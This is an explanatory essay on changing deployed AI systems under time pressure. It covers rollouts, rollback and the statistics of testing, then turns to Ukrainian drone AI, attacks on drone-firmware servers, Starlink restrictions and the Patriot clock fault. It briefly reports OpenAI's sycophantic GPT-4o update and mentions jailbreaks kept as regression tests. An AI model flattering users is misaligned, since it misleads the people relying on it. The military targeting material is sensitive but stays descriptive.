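# Changing deployed AI systems during live use and under time pressure

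## Kinds of change to a running AI system, and what a test result covers

Developers keep changing AI systems after release, while people depend on them. They retrain a model on newer data, reword its instructions, adjust a filter, or replace part of the software that delivers its answers. Any such change is an update. Many updates are scheduled, but others are rushed because an enemy has altered its radio jamming, an attacker has found a way past a safeguard, a regulator has set a deadline, or many users are complaining.

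While engineers test a correction, the known fault goes on doing harm, but if they cut the testing short, the correction may add a new fault, possibly a worse one. This second risk is familiar from ordinary software. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guide to running large online services, says that new program versions and configuration changes trigger most of the company's incidents. It adds that a business cannot stop making changes, since bug fixes and security patches are changes too. The risk is most acute with a hotfix, an update that engineers make quickly to correct a live problem, with less testing than a normal release.

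### The layers of a running system

A chatbot or coding assistant consists of several layers, and its operator can usually change one without changing the others. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and changing them means training it further. This tends to be slow. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly the first year after launch, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But the code-editor company Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and releases new weights as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. To undo a change of weights, the operator has to put the old ones back on every server. This took OpenAI about 24 hours when it withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025, partly because staff were trying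 not to cause new problems.

The system prompt is only text that gives a language model the operator's standing instructions before the user's message. In the same incident, OpenAI rewrote the prompt late on a Sunday night to soften the model's behaviour, and began replacing the weights on Monday.

The harness is the software around the model that manages its memory, tools and settings. Claude Code, the programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, has a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default from high to medium on 4 March 2026, because long reasoning could make the program look frozen, and reversed this on 7 April after users complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent. Changing a default is a small edit, but Anthropic spent the 34 days hearing the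 complaints, trying milder remedies such as on-screen notices, and deciding what to do.

Filters are separate programs that screen what enters or leaves the model. An operator can tighten or loosen one without retraining the model, though a tighter filter blocks more harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that when a new version of the GPT-5.6 Sol model did worse than its predecessor on tests for disallowed sexual content, the company relied on an extra safeguard outside the model to keep graphic material from users.

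Input data means the documents, search results or sensor readings that the system draws on. A shop can change its assistant's answers in a minute by replacing the file from which the assistant reads the refund policy, and can restore the old file just as quickly. But input data can also change without the shop deciding anything, such as when suppliers rewrite their web pages or camera lenses get dirty.

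Serving software sends each request to a machine and runs the model there. Engineers change it to save money or add capacity, and a mistake can make the model give worse answers even though its weights haven't changed. In a notice quoted by the software blogger Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic dated one such bug from 5 August to 4 September 2025 and another from 26 August to 5 September. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), there were three bugs in all, and outside commenters pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware. A fix to serving software may be quick to install, but a month can pass before anyone traces the fault.

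### Releasing an update and taking it back

Engineers have a few standard ways to limit the damage from a bad update. One is the regression test, which is repeated after each change to check whether the update has broken something that used to work. It looks for negative flips, which are cases the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company keeps the jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals) that testers found in earlier periods, and checks new models against them. Regression tests are easy to rerun, so they suit hotfixes, but they cover only faults that someone has already thought of or encountered.

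In a staged rollout, the operator releases an update to a small share of users or machines first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Google calls the first group the canary. In Google's example, a release makes 20% of the requests it handles fail. If the canary receives only 5% of traffic, the overall error rate rises by one percentage point instead of 20, and engineers can immediately see where the errors come from by comparing the canary with the other 95%.

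The canary has to be large enough, and run long enough, to resemble the full service. A trial at a quiet hour will probably miss faults that appear only under heavy load. But a team that releases twenty times a day cannot run a week-long canary for each release. The chapter notes this conflict, which an emergency makes worse.

Rollback means returning a system to its previous version. In Google's example, a team that cannot roll back has to find the defect, write a patch and release it while the service is failing. Rollback works best when the previous version was acceptable. It is much less attractive after a hotfix for a security hole, because the old version still has the hole.

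### One configuration, under stated conditions

A pre-deployment evaluation is a set of tests that developers or outside assessors run on a system before its release. It covers one arrangement of the layers, which Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, calls a configured system: the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting of use. If one component changes, some of the evidence no longer applies. Srivastava proposes recording with every test result its exact configuration, an expiry date and the components it depends on, so that a change cancels only the affected results. This would suit fast updates, but Srivastava has not yet tried the scheme in practice, and it relies on someone listing the dependencies correctly. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o gives some reason to doubt that such a list would be complete. Several training changes had each looked beneficial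 when tested alone, but the company came to suspect that they did harm in combination.

A product name does not reliably identify a configuration. In August 2026 the name GPT-5.6 Sol covered two models, a July version in OpenAI's Codex and Work products and an August version in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most people use, and ran many of them without the outside safeguards. It ran the capability tests at the highest setting, to find the upper limit. Both choices make sense, but the results describe the model under different conditions. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the new model did significantly worse than its predecessor, while an experiment with live users showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI had designed the simulations to be difficult and adversarial, so neither result invalidates the other. The company said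 it would look into the disparity.

Test results also depend on the method of testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured rate of harmful answers depends on how testers provoke the model, score its replies and sample the prompts, as well as on the model itself. Testers also make simple errors. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark nineteen days after publishing the system card, because it had misconfigured the original tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

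A careful test result can go out of date even if the system is not updated, because the conditions the system meets can come to differ from those it was trained or tested in. This difference is called distribution shift. The usual advice is to keep the two sets of conditions close. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends matching the prompt format, style of interaction and difficulty of tasks to real use as far as is practical. But Jackson and colleagues found it much easier to simulate the computer on which a coding model works than the person directing it. A trial with real users avoids part of this problem, but Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that it does not deal with conditions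 that shift over time.

### The rule of three

If engineers test an update in n independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This standard statistical result is called the rule of three.

If the true failure rate is p, n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the exact upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which appears in the medical paper *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The 95% means that if the failure rate were at the limit or higher, all n trials would pass at most one time in twenty.

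If a service handles 1,000 requests a second and its engineers send 1% of them to an updated version for ten minutes, the new version receives 6,000 requests. If none fails, the rule gives 3/6,000, so the trial rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 2,000. A fault at that rate would cause 43,200 failures a day at full traffic. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 would have about a 55% chance of causing no failures during the trial, and would then cause 8,640 a day at full traffic.

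A failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials to rule out. Kaur calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 trials without a failure; for a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same formula gives 2,995. Showing that a patch has lowered the rate is harder still. Suppose a patch is meant to halve a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, and testers run 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test set, without a harmful reply. That result would occur about 59% of the time if the patch had no effect and 77% of the time if it halved the rate, so it is only weak evidence that the patch worked.

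All of this assumes that trials are independent, which is often untrue of live traffic. If the 6,000 requests came from 300 conversations of 20 messages each, and the fault depends on something about the conversation, the effective number of trials is nearer 300 and the limit nearer 1%. A single customer's script may also send thousands of almost identical requests. Some faults also need time to appear. One bug that Anthropic introduced into Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a ten-minute trial of newly opened sessions could not have triggered it, however much traffic the trial received.

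An attacker breaks the assumption more thoroughly, by searching for inputs that make the system fail instead of sending typical ones. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares results from three developers, and none of their published test counts can simply be used as n. OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of a single task, Anthropic's counted tasks with thirty attempts at each, and Google's counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded.

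The rule also covers only failures that somebody would notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study records no harms, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long. The first question matters a great deal for language models, because web services commonly monitor for error codes and slow responses. Those checks miss a fluent wrong answer, which arrives on time with a success code.

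Jones and colleagues learn more from a small test by estimating how likely each question is to draw a bad answer, even when no bad answer has yet appeared. To do this, they ask the model each question many times or read its internal probabilities. They then extend the trend among the ten riskiest questions to a much larger number of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough for an early warning but not for a guarantee, and the method assumes that the questions at deployment resemble those in the test.

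### When one more test is worth the delay

A simple inequality helps with the choice between testing and haste. Let q be the chance that a patch is bad, c the chance that a further test would catch a bad patch, L the loss if a bad patch goes live, h the harm the existing fault does each hour, and t the hours the test takes. Releasing at once costs q × L on average. Testing first costs h × t in delay, plus q × (1 − c) × L for the bad patches that slip through. Testing is the better choice when

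q × c × L > h × t

With q at 5%, c at 60% and L at 1,000 units of harm, the left side is 30. If waiting causes 10 units of harm an hour, the test is worth running if it takes less than three hours. If waiting causes 100 units an hour, the limit falls to 18 minutes. A staged rollout also lowers the limit, by reducing L. If releasing to 5% of users first, with a quick rollback ready, cuts L from 1,000 to 50, the limit is nine minutes when waiting causes 10 units an hour.

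The numbers in this example are invented, and a team in the middle of an incident will have only rough guesses for q and c. The guess for c should also change as testing goes on. The first ten minutes of the trial described above have a 45% chance of revealing the fault that affects one request in 10,000. The next ten minutes add 25 percentage points, and the ten after that add 14. It therefore makes more sense to apply the inequality to each additional period of testing than to apply it once to the whole trial.

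The formula leaves out several factors. When a test catches a bad patch, the original fault keeps doing harm until a second patch is ready. A false alarm in testing can delay a good patch. The hourly harm may rise, as it does when more attackers learn of a security hole, and writing the patch in haste raises q. Staged release leaves most users exposed to the old fault for longer. The formula also requires all harms to be in one unit and adds them up regardless of who suffers them or whether anyone can undo them. Srivastava, who uses a similar expected-loss calculation, limits it to harms with a measurable severity and would not let a business benefit offset a consequence that the operator has ruled out.

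## Ukraine: drone software rewritten in step with enemy jamming

Distribution shift is usually accidental, but in the war between Russia and Ukraine, each army causes it deliberately by jamming the other side's drones, hiding vehicles from their cameras and setting out decoys. Ukraine made about 2 million drones in 2024, mostly small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. A jammer drowns out the radio signal that carries the video and the pilot's commands. Ukrainian companies have responded by moving part of the pilot's work onto a chip in the drone, and they have to keep updating its software as Russian countermeasures change.

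The most detailed public account of this work, available by June 2025, is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. It explains the technology well, but most of its performance figures come from people who make, sell or use the equipment, not from published tests.

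### What the AI does

The most common function is last-mile targeting, in which software flies the final approach. The pilot flies towards the target, selects a vehicle on the screen and flips a switch. In a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm then tracks the vehicle and another controls the flight, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. If jamming then cuts the radio link, the drone keeps flying towards the vehicle. The module costs roughly $70, according to The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. Simpler versions follow a patch of pixels and can lose the vehicle when it drives into shadow. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says the company's newer software recognises the object itself.

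Target recognition comes earlier, when the software searches the picture and marks anything it identifies as a tank, truck or soldier. The pilot normally decides whether to attack. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that such software can tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. She partly blames the training footage, most of which comes from cheap analogue cameras.

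Navigation software replaces the satellite signals that jammers block. A long-range drone compares its camera images with satellite images and terrain data that its crew loaded before take-off. Its route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints, and the drone must cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 km wide along the border.

Other AI systems work on the ground. The defence ministry's Avengers team builds models that find Russian equipment in drone video. The results go into Delta, the armed forces' shared digital map. Zvook uses a network of microphones and a model that classifies sounds to detect low-flying drones and missiles.

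### How countermeasures make it obsolete

Russian units use portable jammers that protect the 200 to 300 m around a valuable object, and large ones that cover much wider areas. Last-mile targeting works well against the portable kind because the pilot can lock on from outside the protected zone. But in the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone company noted that Russia was placing jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Drones then struggled to stay connected from the moment of launch. If a pilot loses the video before choosing a target, the software has nothing to lock on to. One targeting system, VGI-9, partly solves this by letting the pilot make the drone hold its height, speed and direction until it has flown through the jamming.

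Both armies also use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage. A recognition model trained on pictures of bare tanks may do badly on tanks under netting. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models for this reason.

An enemy can make a model much less useful without trying to deceive it. In 2022, Avengers trained its first models on video from fixed cameras beside major roads. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, their vehicles largely stopped using those roads, and the models lost much of their value. The team switched to drone video, which showed objects at different angles, resolutions and sizes.

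Retraining cannot fix a hardware fault. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, and the drone's radio used fixed frequencies that Russian jammers easily blocked. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to develop a different drone.

### An update, from the failure to the next flight

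Zvook is a rare example with a reported timescale. When Russia introduces a new type of drone or missile, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model on its sound, and then upgrades the listening stations remotely. Detections typically appear in Delta within 12 seconds, and CSIS puts the false positive rate at 1.6%.

That figure doesn't measure how many real drones the network misses, or whether a retrained model still recognises older types. Ukraine keeps many of its radars switched off until Zvook raises an alert, since Russia can locate and attack a radar that is transmitting. If an update made Zvook miss an older type of drone, the nearby radar might stay off too. A regression test on stored recordings of every known type would be an easy precaution, but the public accounts do not show whether the team runs one.

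An update to a drone's vision involves more people. Suppose a unit's drones start losing their lock on trucks under a new kind of netting. Nobody seems to have published the history of any one fix like this, but most of the steps are known.

ZIR System, which makes a recognition kit about the size of a bar of soap, continuously collects reports of problems from new pilots. The company also needs pictures of the new netting, which it can gather from its own work at the front, from social media, or by turning to the ministry. Drone crews stream video into VEZHA, a part of Delta where operators log the vehicles and strikes they see.

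People then have to label the pictures. The ministry did not have enough staff for this, so volunteers and private companies help, following rules from Avengers on things like resolution and season. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the collection held more than 5 million labelled frames by September 2026.

The manufacturer asks for footage from the collection that resembles its own drone's, with a similar camera, resolution and flying height. It trains its model inside the ministry's closed system, now called Avengers AI Labs, and British companies joining the platform in 2026 cannot download the data. The ministry also removes identifying details and delays the release of footage to protect troops who are still fighting. A company that relies on this collection must therefore wait for pictures of the new netting,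 and the ministry has not said how long the delay is.

Small models are fairly quick to retrain. Ukrainian developers prefer them because they run on cheap chips, and Avengers found them more accurate on drone footage than one large model. A team can also retrain the model for one camera without changing the others.

Avengers first tests a model on a computer, using a set of pictures that it keeps out of training. For a particular tank, the set includes different colours and examples in bushes or under an anti-drone net. This is a sensible regression test, and it helps measure how often a model raises a false alarm. But it can't test for the new netting until someone has added pictures of it.

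Flight tests come next. Manufacturers can apply to use a military range through Iron Polygon, a service run by two ministries and the General Staff. A 2024 demonstration by the American company Shield AI is an example of a demanding trial. Its V-BAT reconnaissance drone first flew at a range with seven powerful jammers running at once. Ukrainian forces then flew it about 95 km into contested territory, where it found a Russian anti-aircraft battery and relayed the position for a rocket strike. Development at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology platform, also includes combat trials. In May 2025 the minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced that Brave1 had tested in combat a drone that carries two smaller attack drones.

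Because the software runs on a separate module, a manufacturer can update or replace it without redesigning the drone. Fitting the kit to an unfamiliar drone model takes longer. ZIR needs several weeks to a month because each model requires manual adjustment.

Finally, the unit sees whether the drones hit more often. A large improvement would show up quickly. If the true hit rate were 20%, a set of ten flights would produce eight or more hits less than once in 10,000 tries. A moderate loss is much harder to detect. The unit would need about 330 flights with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 75% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level. By then the weather, the targets and the jamming may all have changed. An FPV attack drone also destroys itself, and when jamming has cut the video, the crew may not learn why it missed.

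There are few dated figures for how often the software changes, and Zvook's one-week figure is one of them. The best count comes from the Russian side, where volunteers who modify commercial drones released the first version of their software in July 2023 and had reached version 53 by July 2025, or about one version every two weeks. *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, published by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, gives a slower pace, but for battlefield technology in general.

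### Admission to service, and whether an update needs a new test

Ukraine admits weapons through a procedure called codification, which ends with a NATO stock code. *Codification of military equipment samples*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, sets out the steps that applied before a reform in March 2026. The manufacturer writes a test programme, carries out the tests and submits a report with evidence for each declared characteristic. A military representative checks the design documents, and a temporary commission compares the test results with the declared performance. The procedure therefore relies mainly on the manufacturer's own tests to establish whether a drone performs as declared.

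Changes to a product already in production fall under separate rules. If the manufacturer improves the product's performance, changes its operating conditions or adds a variant, it has to carry out what the ministry calls type tests. It agrees the test programme with the military representative, who picks the samples and takes part in the tests. The tests have to be extensive enough to show how the change affects performance, and if they do not confirm the benefit, the manufacturer may not adopt the change. A minor change, such as correcting an error that does not affect performance, needs only an approved notice.

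The ministry does not mention software or AI models in these instructions, so how they apply to a retrained model is a matter of interpretation. An update that extends recognition from 1 km to 1.5 km improves performance and would seem to need type tests. An update that restores the original 1 km after Russia has changed its camouflage leaves every declared figure unchanged, so a manufacturer could argue that a notice is enough. Yet the second update may change the weights just as much as the first and can just as easily cause negative flips. The rule depends on what the manufacturer has declared, and a range in kilometres is little guide to which objects the model confuses.

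The government has since loosened the checks around this procedure. In June 2025 it allowed the military to accept drones without sending representatives if the maker supplied a quality certificate, as the technology news site dev.ua reported in *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed the acceptance of drones and electronic warfare*. The reform of 2 March 2026 went further by letting manufacturers write and approve their own technical specifications, according to the law firm Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*. The state now buys tactical drones without its standard quality checks, and the manufacturer takes full responsibility for their performance and safety. Manufacturers also no longer have to wait for a state customer to confirm a need for the product, the ministry explains in dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense simplifies codification*. It remains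 unclear how type tests fit with specifications that manufacturers approve themselves.

A military unit's commander can also now use a single document to approve rebuilding a drone from other components, according to *Simplified write-offs of equipment and streamlined UAV reconfiguration*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. This used to require permission from the Command of the Logistics Forces. The rule concerns hardware, but a new camera also changes the images the recognition software receives, which can make earlier tests less reliable even if the model is unchanged.

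The case for such light rules is that people die with each hour of delay, while a failed update to an attack drone usually means losing a cheap aircraft and missing a target. A fault that leads a crew to attack civilians or its own side does far greater harm, and that harm can't be undone. The ministry's published steps do not set a separate test for such faults. The main protection is the pilot, who has to confirm the target before the software takes over.

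### Recognition ranges and hit rates

CSIS reports that target recognition range has increased from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. But according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer that had been testing such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was "raw" and that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 m. Both accounts may be accurate for different equipment. A tank at 1 km covers only a quarter of the picture area it covers at 500 m, so a sharper camera makes a great difference. These figures are given without the camera, weather or error rate they apply to.

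The figures for hits have similar gaps. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies told CSIS that navigation software raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS summarises this by saying that strikes are three to four times more likely to succeed, although a rise from 10% to 80% would be eightfold. It also reports that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. A success rate of 10–20% already implies an average of five to ten drones per hit, so this isn't independent confirmation.

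CSIS's interviewees put the success rate of highly skilled pilots without the software at 30–50%, so if commanders gave the new modules to their best crews first, part of the apparent gain would be due to the pilots. Azhnyuk claims a similar increase, from 20% to 80%, based on preliminary results from one brigade that uses The Fourth Law's products. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but Azhnyuk sells the product, and the claim leaves out which missions counted and what the weather was like. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones is driven by marketing.

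Documented failures show some of the problems that averages leave out. In a trial in western Ukraine, a V-BAT photographed a civilian car serving as the target and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which was to find the car by itself. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it corrected itself and reached the car without help from its operators. In combat, that delay would use up battery power and give the target time to leave. A test in dry weather would have missed the problem. Video from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning aside at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris.

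Official publicity is less informative. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* advertises software that detects Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds, but this figure doesn't show how often the detections are correct. There appear to be no public test results for 2026 on hit rates or recognition ranges, before or after an update.

### Has the AI revolution arrived?

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI drones on the battlefield at scale. Manufacturers had struggled with weak guidance algorithms, and both armies were turning to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, equal to only about 0.5% of the drones it built that year.

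The disagreement since then is partly about definitions. The institute did not count a drone as fully AI-enabled if a person had to choose its target. By that standard, last-mile targeting is a modest use of machine learning. The Kyiv Independent, writing after August 2025, described last-mile targeting as fairly standard on FPV drones, but as simple software that had changed little in over a year. Last-mile targeting therefore seems to have spread widely, while drones that choose their own targets remained rare.

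Evidence from 2026 shows further growth, though much of it concerns drones in general. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said in September that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes, a figure that includes drones with no AI. The larger training collection is more relevant. But when Britain's defence ministry invited companies to use the collection that month, it particularly wanted technology that would let drones work fully without communications or satellite navigation, which suggests that this problem had not yet been solved.

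Ukraine's most important advance of the year also depended on keeping pilots connected to their drones. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that since the spring of 2026, satellite communications from the American company SpaceX have allowed Ukrainian drones to hit moving vehicles dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front. When SpaceX restricted the service in October, several operations failed. Drones that could find and attack their targets alone would have been affected much less. Simple AI functions are now common, so the institute's finding needs some updating, but important missions still failed in October 2026 when pilots lost their connection.

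### Attacks on the servers that distribute updates

Updating drones quickly requires a fast way to deliver software to them, which an enemy can attack. The best-documented case is Russian. A volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front modifies the firmware (built-in software) of commercial drones made by the Chinese company DJI. Its version, called 1001, removes limits on height and distance, lets the drone fly without satellite navigation and stops it from broadcasting its identity.

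To keep the firmware from Ukrainians and civilians, the group does not offer it for download. Instead, soldiers take their drones to a service centre, where a specially prepared laptop receives new versions from the group's server. Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, counts more than 400 such centres by August 2024. The group claimed 250,000 modified drones by the end of May 2025. Outsiders cannot verify this figure, but Shakirov finds it plausible because it amounts to only one or two drones per centre a day.

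In July 2025, attackers broke into the group's servers, displayed a false message on the laptops and shut the servers down. The group told the service centres to disconnect their laptops. It first called the risk of tampering extremely low, and later said it had confirmed that nobody had altered the firmware installed in the week before the attack. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that nobody had claimed responsibility and that the extent of the damage was unclear.

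Shakirov estimates that the pause could have held back 500 to 560 drones a day, although soldiers had other ways to modify them. Altered firmware could have done far more harm, because at that rate a hidden fault would have reached nearly 4,000 drones in a week. According to Shakirov, nobody can remove the 1001 firmware once it is installed, so the owners could not have returned to DJI's version. The group's check covered only one week and might have missed the attackers' changes if they had gained access earlier.

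An earlier attack, in February 2024, stopped users of another Russian volunteer project from updating their drone controllers. Ukraine's military intelligence and a group called the IT Army of Ukraine both claimed credit. Later in July 2025, hackers claimed to have delayed thousands of drones by attacking the Russian manufacturer Gaskar. The company said it was working normally, and The Record could not verify the hackers' account.

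Ukraine's own systems have similar weak points. Zvook's stations take their software from a remote source. Many companies train their models on the same collection of labelled pictures, so someone who altered the labels could affect several manufacturers at once. In 2022, Ukrainian officials accused Russian hackers of aiming data-stealing malware at Delta, and said they had stopped the operation during preparation. Ukrainian companies encrypt the AI software on their drones, and VGI-9 requires a PIN code before each mission. These measures make a captured drone less useful to Russia but would not stop a faulty update from the manufacturer.

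### Starlink: changes by an outside provider

Ukrainian units also depend on software they do not control. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, carries drone video and commands across much of the front. A worldwide outage on the evening of 24 July 2025 left Ukrainian forces without it for about two and a half hours, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025). Crews flew combat missions without video, and one drone commander said his unit had postponed several operations. SpaceX blamed a failure of internal software services in its core network. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, called for more varied means of communication.

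SpaceX made the changes of early 2026 deliberately, at Ukraine's request. Russian troops had been using smuggled Starlink terminals, and by the end of 2025 they were mounting them on attack drones, which pilots could then steer over long distances despite jamming. SpaceX first made terminals stop working above a set speed. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, gives the limit as 90 km/h, while The Record cites a preliminary figure of about 75 km/h. The two figures may refer to different dates. In Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser*, the adviser Serhii Beskrestnov called the first restrictions a temporary emergency measure that would give way to a properly considered solution.

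The longer-term solution was a list of approved terminals. Military communications officers entered their units' terminals in Delta, civilians registered theirs at a public service centre, and businesses could apply online from 3 February, according to *Countering russian drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. SpaceX cut off the unregistered terminals on 5 February, according to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), so businesses had about two days to register online.

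Beskrestnov, who was responsible for the matter, said the change caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems. Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Starlink in strike drones that reached Kyiv* reports that he also acknowledged difficulties in units that had not submitted their details in time. These difficulties were the equivalent of negative flips. The ministry could correct each case by adding the terminal to the list, though the unit might have no connection in the meantime.

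Traffic data suggest that the block had a large effect. Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell sharply on 4 February and then averaged 25–30% of its earlier level, according to Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection*, which cites figures from the internet company Cloudflare. Militarnyi takes this as a sign that Russia found no way round the block. But some of the lost traffic may have come from Ukrainians who had not registered, since Russian troops would otherwise have been using more than twice as much as everyone else in the country combined. Russia also adapted quickly by other means, and by 9 February Beskrestnov was reporting mass deliveries of terminals that used Russian satellites.

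On 14 October 2026 a Starlink speed limit began disconnecting Ukraine's own drones above 160 km/h. The threshold fell to 60–80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Ukrainian officials said the limits had disrupted combat missions, as reported in The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) states that SpaceX acted without warning, at the request of the White House. Meduza also attributes the decision to the Trump administration, citing unnamed sources in Western media, but says it is unclear how officials were choosing the limits.

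Nobody had changed the drones' software, so earlier tests of their cameras and guidance were still valid. But those tests could not show whether a pilot could connect to a fast-moving drone on a given morning. The Ukrainian ministry had requested the February restrictions and could restore a terminal that SpaceX had wrongly cut off, but it could neither approve nor reverse the October change. A second communications system, which Brovdi had urged almost fifteen months earlier, would have helped.

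## The Patriot missile: a software correction that arrived a day late

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile flew towards Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, and the Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not fire. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers in the United States had already corrected the software fault that probably caused the failure, but the corrected version reached Dhahran a day after the attack.

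The Patriot system ran conventional automated software with no machine learning, but few AI failures have left as complete a public record as its failure did. Most of that record comes from *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a study by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress. GAO staff interviewed the officials who maintained the software and checked the program code themselves.

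### A tenth of a second in 24 bits

When the radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. It then processes signals only from the range gate, a small area around that point. If the object appears there, the system confirms that it is a Scud and tracks it. If the range gate is in the wrong place, the computer filters out the missile's signal.

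The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, starting from zero when the crew switched the system on. To convert the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. Its binary digits run 0.000110011001100… without end, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. If the computer keeps 23 digits after the point and drops the rest, the stored value is

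0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.0999999046

Each tick is therefore too short by 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ seconds, or about a ten-millionth of a second. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, so the total error is

3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds

GAO calculated how far this would move the range gate away from a Scud:

| Hours since last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
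| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply that a Scud travels at about 2,000 metres per second, but GAO also gives its speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last shift about 575 m. The discrepancy makes little difference to the outcome, because the system lost its target once the gate had shifted by 50%. That took about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

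The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the army kept batteries in fixed positions and used them against missiles flying at five times the speed of sound. The shift grows with both running time and target speed, so both changes made it worse.

### From the Israeli data to the attack

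American crews had little chance of finding the fault themselves because the Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders decided against attaching portable ones for fear of an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running.

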